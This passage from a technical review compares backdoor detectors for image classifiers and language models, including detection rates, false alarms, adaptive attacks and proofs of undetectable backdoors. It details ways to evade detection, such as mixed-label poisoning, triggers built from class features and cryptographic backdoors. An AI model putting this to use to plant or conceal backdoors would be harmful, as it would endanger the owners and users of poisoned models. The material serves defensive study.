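Yang and colleagues used one of the harder tests to evaluate CSO, their method for blocking a label's normal features. For each attack, they found the lowest poisoning rate at which it still succeeded about 90% of the time, trained ten models at that rate, and ran every detector five times on each model. A run counted as successful only if the detector named the right label. The table shows the percentage of successful runs on CIFAR-10 for three detectors, and the last row shows how often they flagged clean models.

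| Attack | Source classes | Poisoning rate | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | all | 0.1% | 90 | 82 | 92 |
| Faint patch | all | 5% | 82 | 98 | 100 |
| Faint patch | one | 2% | 60 | 52 | 84 |
| Faint patch, mixed-label | one | 2% | 48 | 12 | 78 |
| Warped image (WaNet) | all | 5% | 26 | 90 | 88 |
| Warped image (WaNet) | one | 5% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Label-consistent | all | 5% | 0 | 30 | 76 |
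| Reduced colour depth (Bpp) | all | 1% | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| False alarms on clean models | | | 28 | 14 | 4 |

In the label-consistent attack, which is a clean-label attack, the attacker distorts images of the chosen class to make them harder for the network to recognise, then adds the trigger, which gives the network an easier feature to learn. In the mixed-label attack, the attacker also adds images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The table's poisoning rate for this attack includes only the mislabelled images.

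### Low poisoning rates

The BadNets patch needed only 50 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, detectors that had done well in their developers' tests did much worse. UNICORN, which reconstructs triggers without assuming how the attacker adds them, reportedly detected 95% of BadNets attacks when 5% of the data was poisoned. With 0.1% poisoned, Yang and colleagues measured a detection rate of 54%, and UNICORN also flagged 48% of the clean models. BTI-DBF, another trigger-reconstruction method, fell from a reported 100% to 72%, with a threshold so low that it flagged every clean model. With a strict threshold, it detected 12% of the poisoned models and still flagged 60% of the clean ones.

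These comparisons mix the effect of the poisoning rate with other differences between the original tests and the new ones. Yang and colleagues also raised the rate to 10% in their own experiments, which gives a fairer comparison. MM-BD's detection rate rose from 30% to 78% for the label-consistent attack and from 0% to 66% for Bpp. With CSO, it rose from 76% to 100% and from 36% to 88%, respectively.

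CSO therefore only partly compensates for the weaker signal. At a poisoning rate of 1%, MM-BD with CSO missed the infected label in almost two thirds of runs, even though the Bpp trigger worked on 99.6% of images.

HTell, which feeds random numbers into a network's last layers, is less sensitive to the poisoning rate. Yu and colleagues tested it on patch triggers in three sizes of network, and it caught 43 of 48 infected models at a rate of 1% and all 48 at 10%. The scores in *Model X-ray* also separated infected models from clean ones better as the rate rose from 1% to 20%, although some attacks were weaker at 1%.

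### Few source classes

*Model X-ray* reports a test that varied how many classes the trigger affects, using BadNets on CIFAR-10 with ten models per setting. MM-BD's AUROC was 1.0 when the trigger redirected all ten classes to one label, 0.57 with five source classes, 0.006 with two and 0.08 with one. The AUROC of Model X-ray's area score fell much less, from 1.0 with ten source classes to 0.97 with two and 0.86 with one.

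An AUROC of 0.006 is far below the 0.5 or so that chance would give, so the margins of infected and clean models evidently still differed, but in the opposite direction to the one MM-BD tests for. A defender could reverse the score, but would first have to know that the attack had few source classes, because the usual direction is correct for all-to-one attacks.

Neural Cleanse's AUROC hardly changed in the same test, at 0.88 for ten source classes and 0.83 for one, probably because a trigger aimed at one source class also affects images from others. Yang and colleagues found that a one-to-one BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10 also redirected 54% of images from other classes, which made it about half as broad as an all-to-one trigger.

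WaNet and Bpp caused the least collateral damage, at 4% and 3%. Among the ordinary one-to-one attacks, they were also the two that MM-BD with CSO caught least often, at 20% and 36%. Plain MM-BD's detection rate for WaNet fell from 90% to 0% when the attack used one source class instead of all of them.

Restricting the source classes doesn't always help the attacker, though. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, UNICORN caught 80% of one-to-one BadNets models but only 54% of all-to-one models. Neural Cleanse also did slightly better on the one-to-one attack, catching 94% compared with 90%.

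### The mixed-label attack

Yang and colleagues designed the mixed-label attack to remove collateral damage. If stickered warning signs keep the label "warning", the network can't fit the training data by associating the sticker alone with "speed limit", so it has to learn the combination of sticker and stop sign.

Yang and colleagues tested how many of these extra images an attacker needs by keeping the mislabelled BadNets images at 0.1% of the training set and varying the number of correctly labelled ones. Without the extra images, the detection rate of MM-BD with CSO was 96%. It fell to 76% when they made up 0.05% of the training set, to 62% at 0.2% and to 46% at 0.3%. Over the same range, collateral damage fell from 54% to 12%. The extra images weakened the attack only slightly, with its success rate falling from 92% without them to 89% at the highest setting.

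In this experiment, detection gets worse even as the total amount of poisoned data rises. The poisoning rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how easily a backdoor can be detected. Detection also depends on whether the added images strengthen or restrict the link between the trigger and the infected label.

The attack also worked on other image collections and on a vision transformer. For traffic signs with seven source classes, the extra images reduced collateral damage from 99% to 7% and lowered the detection rate of MM-BD with CSO from 92% to 58%. On a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet, the detection rate fell from 100% to 66%. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, it fell from 78% with the ordinary attack to 20% with mixed-label BadNets.

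A backdoor can be detected even when its collateral damage is low. In a mixed-label attack whose trigger changes a single pixel, collateral damage was only 4%, but MM-BD found the infected label in 94% of runs with CSO and 20% without it. The attack needed mislabelled images amounting to 3% of the training set, 30 times as many as BadNets, which may have left a stronger trace.

### Several infected labels

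Detectors that look for one unusual label have trouble when several are infected. In the BadNets experiments in *Model X-ray*, Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.42 when the attack mapped three source classes to three infected labels and 0.28 when it mapped five to five, both below chance. Model X-ray's area score had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.86 in these cases, and 0.75 when all ten labels were infected. The AUROC of its entropy score fell to 0.42 with all ten infected, as expected, because that score mostly measures the largest area.

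The HTell variant for all-to-all attacks detects infected models but does not identify which labels are infected. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it flagged 693 of 700 infected models and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones.

MM-BD can still detect an attack with many triggers if they all lead to one infected label. Yang and colleagues tried an attack with ten such triggers, and plain MM-BD caught it in 90% of runs. Each trigger gives the search another way to reach a large margin, and the label still stands out from the clean ones.

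### Warped, faint and clean-label triggers

The trigger's form matters most for detectors that assume a particular form. Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger as a patch, so it found the infected label in only 26% of runs for the all-to-one WaNet attack, which warps the whole image. MM-BD doesn't assume a form and found the label in 90% of runs. Adding CSO to Neural Cleanse raised its rate to 54%, still well below MM-BD without CSO.

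Detectors can still catch a faint trigger, though results can vary by detector. The chessboard attack adds a pattern to the whole image that changes each pixel by only 3 steps out of 255. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD both caught the all-to-one version in every run. However, the whole-image blend described earlier evaded Model X-ray's entropy score.

Detection rates for clean-label attacks also vary widely. Yang and colleagues tested three more of these attacks on CIFAR-10, each with its developers' default settings. MM-BD caught the faint wave pattern in every run, with or without CSO. CSO raised MM-BD's detection rate from 76% to 94% for an attack that imitates reflections in glass, and from 16% to 56% for Narcissus, which also evaded most of the detectors in Arazzi and Nocera's tests. A backdoor can evidently leave a strong trace in the model even when the training labels are correct.

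HTell's variant for attacks without a single dominant label flagged 86 of 88 models infected by clean-label attacks, including all 22 infected with Narcissus. It also flagged 3 of 30 clean models. It detected Narcissus at a much higher rate than CSO, but CSO was tested on identifying the infected label, which is harder.

### Unreliable triggers

An attacker may accept a trigger that works only some of the time, for example if the trigger will appear repeatedly. Benchmarks usually require a high attack success rate, which excludes models with such triggers. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, tested some of its rejected models to see whether they were harder to detect.

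The results differed between two language tasks. In one, models answered questions about a text, and the trigger changed the answer. Reese and colleagues measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model's answer matches the attacker's. The main contest accepted only models that scored at least 0.75, and most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Detectors did almost as well on the rejected models, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05.

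In the other task, large language models produced an attacker's chosen text. Four detectors had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the contest's models, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied greatly, and the worst was close to guessing. A perfect result on reliable triggers therefore does not guarantee detection of unreliable ones, though 12 models are too few to measure the drop precisely, and neither task assigns labels from a fixed list.

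### Attacks on a single input

The benchmarks almost entirely leave out trigger-free poisoning. CSO, HTell and Model X-ray were tested only on attacks with triggers, and TrojAI also defined its task in terms of triggers. Their detection rates therefore give no direct evidence about an attack like poison frogs, which makes a classifier label one photograph of a fish as a dog.

These detectors would probably miss an attack on a single photograph. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD rely on a repeated pattern, which one photograph does not provide. Model X-ray's planes pass through randomly chosen images, so they would almost certainly miss a small area around one photograph. HTell could respond if the attack changed the network's last layer enough, but relabelling one image might not change it much.

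PoisHygiene and the CSO variant for hidden classes did catch trigger-free attacks, but only ones that captured whole classes of pictures.

### Large benchmarks

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 6,000 infected models and over 700 clean ones, covering 21 attacks and 14 network architectures. On the main part of the benchmark, which has 4,850 infected and 426 clean models, HTell caught 99.03% of the infected models and flagged 2.11% of the clean ones.

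Across the image collections, the detection rate ranged from 97.4% on CIFAR-10 to 100% on MNIST. The method wrongly flagged nine clean models. Given the sample size, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

HTell wrongly flagged nine of the 426 clean models. It names only one label when it flags a model, so it wrongly named nine of the about 26,000 labels in the clean models, or about 0.03%. An owner deciding whether to use a model needs the rate per model, which is about 2%.

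These figures also come from architectures for which Yu and colleagues had already chosen HTell's settings, using other models known to be infected or clean. The settings greatly affect the results. On ResNet-18, HTell caught 99.1% of infected models and flagged 1.1% of clean ones when it used evenly distributed random numbers, but caught 81.3% and flagged 8.2% when the numbers were normally distributed. For EfficientNet, another convolutional network, the normal distribution worked better, catching 96.8% of infected models compared with 62.5% for the even one.

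TrojAI provided a more independent test. The organisers gave competing teams some models to learn from but kept the test models on their own servers. For five image-classification rounds, Reese and colleagues list detectors that reconstruct triggers, and the best AUROC in each round was between 0.86 and 0.93. The best AUROC was 0.95 for models that classify text by sentiment and 0.96 for models that detect objects in pictures. For classifiers of network traffic, the listed detector scored only 0.71.

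Teams could submit a new detector roughly every 12 hours, so they might have adjusted their methods to the hidden test models. The organisers checked for this in one image round, using a further set of models, and found little sign of it. They also found that detectors transferred poorly between rounds, even when the task stayed the same. One team's detectors for the December 2020 image round also worked on models from August 2020, but none worked well on models from February 2021.

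This weak transfer is a reason for caution about HTell's 99%, because a detector can do well on thousands of models that resemble the ones used to tune it and still do badly on another collection.

### Why studies disagree about the same detector

Reported results for MM-BD, for example, differ widely. For all-to-one patch attacks on CIFAR-10, *Model X-ray* reports an AUROC of 1.0. Yang and colleagues, using ResNet-18, found that MM-BD caught 82% of attacked models and flagged 14% of clean ones. Yu and colleagues, using the same architecture and several patches, found that it caught 25% and flagged 10%.

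The poisoning rate cannot explain this, because Yang and colleagues poisoned only 0.1% of the data and Yu and colleagues normally poisoned 10%. In another of Yu and colleagues' ResNet-18 tests, MM-BD caught fewer models as the rate rose, from 5 of 16 at 1% to 4 at 5% and 1 at 10%.

Differences in training are a more likely cause. Yang and colleagues trained their networks for 100 passes through the data with the Adam algorithm, while Yu and colleagues used 50 passes and plain stochastic gradient descent. MM-BD relies on the network overfitting to the trigger, and longer training with a different algorithm could increase that overfitting. Nobody has tested this by varying only the training procedure.

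Detection also depends on the classifier's architecture, so an average across architectures can hide both successes and failures. On the same CIFAR-10 patch attacks, Yu and colleagues found that MM-BD caught 87.5% of infected EfficientNet models but only 6% of infected GoogLeNet models. In *Model X-ray*'s tests on ten ImageNet classes with a vision transformer, MM-BD's AUROC for BadNets was 0.11.

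The studies also score detectors differently. *Model X-ray* uses AUROC, while the other two use detection rates at a chosen threshold. Yu and colleagues readjusted the thresholds of competing detectors for each pair of image collection and architecture, whereas Yang and colleagues kept MM-BD's default settings. *Model X-ray* also gives thresholds for its own scores and reports accuracies of 87.5%, 93.75% and 100% on ready-made models from a public collection. All three are multiples of one sixteenth, so the test was probably very small.

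Each study also found that its own detector was the best overall. Researchers know their own method well and may not get the best results from someone else's. Two of the three researchers behind CSO had also helped develop MM-BD, which may be one reason MM-BD did better in their tests than in Yu and colleagues'.

Some of the disagreement may come from simple mistakes. Yu and colleagues give Neural Cleanse an overall detection rate of 47%, which cannot be right because its rates on the four image datasets included in that figure are all between 53% and 100%. Those rates imply an overall rate of about 56%.

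### Clean models that look infected

Neural Cleanse had no false alarms on clean models in its original tests. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it flagged 28% of clean CIFAR-10 models, 38% of clean traffic-sign models and 90% of clean TinyImageNet models. It also detected every TinyImageNet model infected with BadNets and named the right label, but the high false alarm rate on that dataset makes this result much less meaningful.

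The false alarms come partly from the number of labels and partly from the naturally distinctive classes, such as stop signs, that CSO was designed to handle. Adding CSO reduced MM-BD's false-alarm rate by ten percentage points on each collection: from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10, from 24% to 14% on traffic signs and from 22% to 12% on TinyImageNet. Normal features therefore account for a good share of the false alarms, though not all.

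Some clean models also respond to a pattern much as an infected model responds to a trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* calls these patterns natural backdoors and reports 315 of them in 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet. A network can acquire one by learning a shortcut from its training data. In an example from Reese and colleagues, the pictures of cows always have grass in the background. The network may then rely on the grass, so adding grass to another picture can push the network towards "cow".

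TrojAI's organisers took each team's best detector in the first 12 rounds and counted the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified. They found 126 among 1,730, or about 7%. In most rounds the share was between 4% and 14%.

These models had often undergone more adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. In one text round, half of them were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, although the round used 11 collections. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and many models with the same settings were classified correctly, so the analysis doesn't establish why these models looked infected.

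The organisers also tried to build patches that would work like triggers on clean traffic-sign models. Large patches often succeeded because they could act as a new sign in the picture. When patches had the size and position that the attackers had used, the organisers found none that succeeded more than 80% of the time, excluding those that reproduced an attacker's trigger. The planted triggers almost always worked.

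A success rate can therefore help tell a natural backdoor from a planted one if the detector reconstructs the planted trigger accurately, which is not always possible. In object detection, Reese and colleagues report that patches on clean models can succeed more than half the time, while reconstructions of real triggers often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time. These ranges overlap, so a threshold on success alone would miss some backdoors or flag some clean models.

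Whether a natural backdoor counts as a false alarm depends on what the defender wants to know. Nobody poisoned the training data, so the label is not infected and investigating the supplier would be unjustified. But an attacker who finds the pattern can use it like a planted trigger, so an owner who cares only about safe operation may want to repair the model anyway.

### How many alarms would be correct

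A low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if infected models are rare. Suppose a public repository holds 10,000 models and 1 in 100 is infected. HTell's rates would give the following results:

- Of the 100 infected models, it would flag about 99.
- Of the 9,900 clean models, it would flag 2.11%, or about 209.

About 32% of the alarms (99 of 308) would be correct. Because the false alarm rate is uncertain, that share could be between about 20% and 50%. It would rise to 84% if 1 model in 10 were infected and fall below 5% if 1 in 1,000 were.

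A less accurate detector would be of little use in this repository. Yu and colleagues measured a 35.1% detection rate and a 19.4% false-alarm rate for MM-BD across their benchmark. At those rates, fewer than 2% of the models it flagged here would be infected, compared with 1% of all models in the repository.

HTell's clean verdicts would be much more reliable than its alarms. It would clear about 9,691 clean models and miss about one infected model, so a cleared model would have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being infected. This assumes that attackers use backdoors like those in the benchmark. HTell would miss more infected models in a repository with many head-preserving or trigger-free attacks.

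The defender could also rank the models and inspect the most suspicious first. Yu and colleagues tested this on collections with 10 infected models for every 100 clean ones, and measured average precision. To calculate it, they went down the ranking, noted at each infected model what share of the models so far were infected, and averaged those shares. For CIFAR-10, average precision was between 91% and 100%, depending on the architecture. Infected models were much more common in these collections than in the invented repository, and the same method would have a lower average precision if they were rarer.

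A second detector could check the 308 flagged models. MM-BD with CSO caught 92% of infected models and flagged 4% of clean ones for all-to-one BadNets on CIFAR-10. At those rates, and if its errors were independent of HTell's, the second detector would flag about 91 infected models and 8 clean ones, so 92% of the models flagged by both would be infected. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both detectors may wrongly flag the same clean models. In TrojAI, 126 clean models were each wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams.

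## Can an attacker hide the poisoned part?

Most attacks tested so far were not designed to evade the detector they were tested against. An attacker who knows how a detector works could try to make the poisoned part look healthy by that detector's measure. Two of the teams tried this against their own methods.

### An attacker who knows the reference models

PoisHygiene counts an image as evidence of poisoning only if the clean reference models firmly reject the label, so Guo and colleagues tested an attacker who had full access to those models and chose poisoned inputs that they would also tend to assign the infected label. The table shows the share of searches that ended in an accepted image, alongside the earlier results for an ensemble. The detector flags a label when this share exceeds 50%.

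| Images | Trigger-free, ordinary attacker | Trigger-free, informed attacker | Backdoor, ordinary attacker | Backdoor, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98–100% | 90–93% | 100% | 26–33% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86% | 86–91% | 86–89% | 19–28% |
| GTSRB | 83–86% | 91–93% | 83–96% | 20–21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51–56% | 59–67% | 100% | 5–7% |

The detector still found the trigger-free attacks but missed all the backdoors. Guo and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model relies mainly on the trigger, and that the references have learned similar features. The poisoned model and the references would then give a triggered image the same infected label, so a search for disagreement avoids triggered images. In a trigger-free attack, the poisoned model may combine features differently from the references, so some disagreement remains.

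The trigger-free result is weaker evidence than it looks. In eight of the twelve combinations of attack and collection, the informed attacker's models had a higher acceptance share than the ordinary attacker's, which made the poisoned part easier to find. The informed attack therefore probably did not work as intended, and a better one might succeed in hiding the poisoned part.

The backdoor result also shows a limit of defining the poisoned part by comparison with clean references. If the references also give triggered images the infected label, those images fall outside the measured poisoned part. The attacker has then shrunk that part by exploiting a weakness that clean models share, but the trigger is just as dangerous.

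Guo and colleagues reply that the triggers in these attacks are large and obvious, so people who label images or use the model would easily notice them. This is partly convincing where a person looks at every input. But in their own scenario the attacker controls the training and the defender never sees the training data, so no honest labeller would see the poisoned images. Many classifiers also run without anyone checking the inputs, and the Post-it note on the stop sign worked as a trigger even though it was easy to see. Guo and colleagues support their reply with example pictures of the triggers, but they do not test whether people would find them suspicious.

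Keeping the reference models secret may not help the defender much. A real attacker may not have those models, but inputs that fool one clean network often fool others. Guo and colleagues cite this similarity between networks as a reason why ready-made references can work.

### A trigger made from the infected class's own features

CSO penalises a label's intrinsic features, so an attacker who knows this would want a trigger made of those features. Yang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with "dog" as the infected label and parts of a dog's face as the trigger. They blended the trigger into images of other classes at different strengths. The table shows average cosine similarities to genuine dogs, measured in the network's features.

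| Strength of blend | Similarity, triggered images | Similarity, genuine dogs | Attack success | Detected by MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 88% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 97% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 99.9% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 100% | 90% |

At the highest strength, the triggered images were almost as similar to dog images as other dog images were, and the detector still identified the right label in 90% of runs. It also detected 98% of attacks that used a blended trigger from Qi and colleagues, which reduces the separation between poisoned and clean examples.

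These results are better than the reasoning behind CSO would suggest, because a penalty on dog features should also suppress a trigger made of them. Similarity evidently doesn't predict well how the method will perform. The Bpp trigger was about as similar to its infected class as the strongest dog trigger, but the detector missed most of the all-to-one Bpp attacks. The trigger that varies with the image was only slightly less similar, and the detector caught 84% of those attacks. The poisoning rate may explain part of this difference, since it was only 1% for Bpp. The poisoned network may also have learned more than dog features. To classify a cat with a fragment of a dog's face on it as "dog", the network had to learn to disregard the cat's features, and the penalty on dog features does not suppress that behavior.

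The two detectors probably fared differently because the attackers aimed at different things. The attacker in the PoisHygiene test worked directly on the reference loss, which is half of that detector's evidence. The attacker in the CSO test chose a trigger for its content and did nothing to reduce the infected label's margin, which the detector compares in its final step. Yang and colleagues also assume a weaker attacker, who can only poison the data, while Guo and colleagues assume one who controls the whole model. An attacker with that much control could try to shape both the features and the margin during training, and CSO might then do much worse.

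A defender's own attack proves that the detector can fail if it succeeds, but a failed attempt shows only that this particular attack didn't work. The defender also has less reason than a real attacker to keep improving it. The mixed-label attack, which was not built around CSO's penalty, did more damage than the dog trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Testing individual attacks cannot establish whether any detector could catch them all. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected. Their attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a client, such as a bank that wants to automate its loan decisions. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the classifier approves it.

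Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the classifier returns the attacker's output instead of the normal one. If a signature has 256 bits and only one is valid for each message, a random guess would be right about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts.

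The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, no efficient algorithm without the key can find a single input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ, even with access to the weights. However, a defender who has the weights might notice the signature check, which the construction does not hide. The backdoor's presence is therefore undetectable only to defenders who can only submit inputs and read outputs.

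With this backdoor, the poisoned part exists, but a method that searches decision regions, like PoisHygiene, has no efficient way to reach it. Any images the method did accept would come from ordinary disagreements between the suspect model and the reference, which would exist without the backdoor. There may also be no single infected label to find, because the key holder can choose any output. Retraining might not help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

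Their second construction defeats defenders who have the weights, the architecture and the training data. It works for two kinds of network with one hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and only the output layer is trained. The attacker runs the training correctly and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data (sparse PCA). Under these assumptions, no efficient detector could tell the backdoored networks from clean ones, whichever sign of poisoning it used. But the trigger is the same for every input, so an observer who works it out from one example can reuse it.

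Image classifiers in practice have many layers and adjust all of them, which this proof does not cover. Three papers from 2026 try to close the gap:

- *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks, and defences that examine the weights failed against it in experiments. It has a proof only for an idealised setting. A full proof would probably need a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which nobody has.
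- *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) defines undetectability relative to a chosen collection of clean models. These don't have to resemble the models that ordinary training produces, so a defender who knows what normal weights look like might still notice something.
- *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) has a stronger guarantee, under which no algorithm can detect the backdoor however much computing power it has. It also describes earlier constructions for defenders with the weights, based on obfuscated programs, as far from practical.

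### What an attacker can hide with poisoned data alone

These attackers choose the weights or the random numbers. An attacker who can only add examples to a training set has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning probably would not produce an undetectable backdoor.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result for dirty-label backdoors. The attacker's training procedure takes labelled examples and produces a model that recognises new triggered inputs, so the model must have learned the rule for what counts as a trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training can't install it.

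Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. In the hard version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy rule, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both sets of models scored about 50%, which is chance. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

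The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model doesn't have. Kaneko tried to get them from the backdoored model itself, using the trigger detector PICCOLO to propose likely inputs and the model's responses to label them. The triggers in this test required several strings to appear together. The defender reconstructed the rule for triggers of up to eight strings, but with three or more strings this usually took more examples than it did with true labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed to reconstruct the rule within the limit of 10,000 examples.

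A search that starts with only the weights can therefore reach the poisoned part of some models, though a more complicated trigger makes this harder. The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule and does not guarantee that a detector will notice an unknown backdoor. It also does not cover attacks that carry secret information in the training inputs instead of the labels.

### A trigger or an ordinary feature?

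A more basic problem is that even a defender who has the training data may be unable to tell, by inspecting it or the network, whether there was an attack. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels, and adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained network towards "cat". If cat owners had simply liked to photograph their pets in hats, the training set and the network could have been identical without any tampering.

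Natural backdoors raise the same problem. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball". *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that in one TrojAI round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must make an assumption about the data or the attack, which an attacker can exploit. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, and clustering assumes that poisoned and clean examples are separable in the model's latent space. PoisHygiene assumes that its reference model learned the same task from data without the attacker's pattern. If the reference model were trained on natural photographs of cats in hats, it would also associate hats with cats, and the search would find little disagreement. CSO would have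 a similar problem if its ten clean cat images included some cats in hats, because the penalty would then cover hats too.

The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues prefer is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the average margin of the assigned label on examples with a given feature, for networks whose training data included *k* other examples with it. The strength of the feature is

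s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If adding one more stickered sign to the training set raises the average margin from 1.0 to 1.2, the sticker's strength is 0.2. A successful trigger has to be strong at some point, because it goes from having no effect on the network's predictions to determining them as poisoned examples are added. If some natural feature were stronger still, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason to flag the planted one instead. This view is more useful to an owner who wants a safe model than to someone investigating a supplier.

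They tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 in eight settings, with both dirty-label and clean-label attacks. In each setting, they trained 100,000 networks on random parts of the data, usually half, to estimate how much each example affected the others. The trigger's estimated strength separated poisoned examples from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in seven settings, but only 0.61 in the eighth. In that setting, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, and half of those examples were enough to teach a network the trigger fully, so adding one more made no difference. When they trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUROC rose to 0.99.

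They then removed the most suspicious examples and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images was at least 83% in every setting, compared with 11% to 83% after activation clustering. The results are good evidence that the assumption holds for these attacks, but few defenders could carry out 100,000 training runs.

### Checking an input instead of a model

If a defender cannot always tell that a model has a backdoor, it may still be possible to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

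1. The attacker chooses a clean classifier with two labels and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second classifier that gives the trigger the other label and disagrees with the clean one on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean classifier with a random input, or the altered one with the trigger, and has to say which.

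The trigger in this game is a complete input, so the game also covers trigger-free attacks on one photograph. But the photograph is selected at random, whereas Shafahi and colleagues' attacker could choose the fish photograph. Christiano and colleagues need the random selection because an attacker who chose the trigger could make the altered classifier look just like a clean one.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win without any trusted labels by training reference models on the suspect classifier's answers. The defender labels a small sample of ordinary inputs with the suspect classifier, trains a new classifier on them, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the new classifiers disagree with the suspect about the input in question, the defender rejects it. Suppose the backdoor changes the suspect's answer on one ordinary input in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 then has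 about a 90% chance of containing none of these inputs, so the new classifier learns only the clean behaviour.

The sample must be small enough to miss the backdoor but large enough to learn from. The size needed for learning depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers of the given kind can label in every possible combination. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can become almost certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For a kind of network with a VC dimension of ten million, the backdoor would have to change the network's output on far fewer than one ordinary input in ten million.

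A defender with realistic computing power can still win for any kind of classifier that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But if one-way functions exist and an attacker can thoroughly obfuscate a program, that defender has no strategy that works for every classifier a reasonably small program can express. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, so the threat comes mainly from someone who builds the model by hand.

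They also found that inspecting a small decision tree for a backdoor is far quicker than learning a new classifier. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. Only about one random input in a million reaches a particular answer that lies 20 questions deep, so a backdoor in a small tree has to sit about that deep, and the defender only has to count the questions leading to each answer. Nobody has found an equally reliable check for neural networks.

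A defender may also be able to repair a model without finding the poisoned part. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes do this using only the model's outputs, even when the backdoor is undetectable. The guarantees require the true labels to follow certain mathematical patterns, and the repair does not reveal which label was infected.
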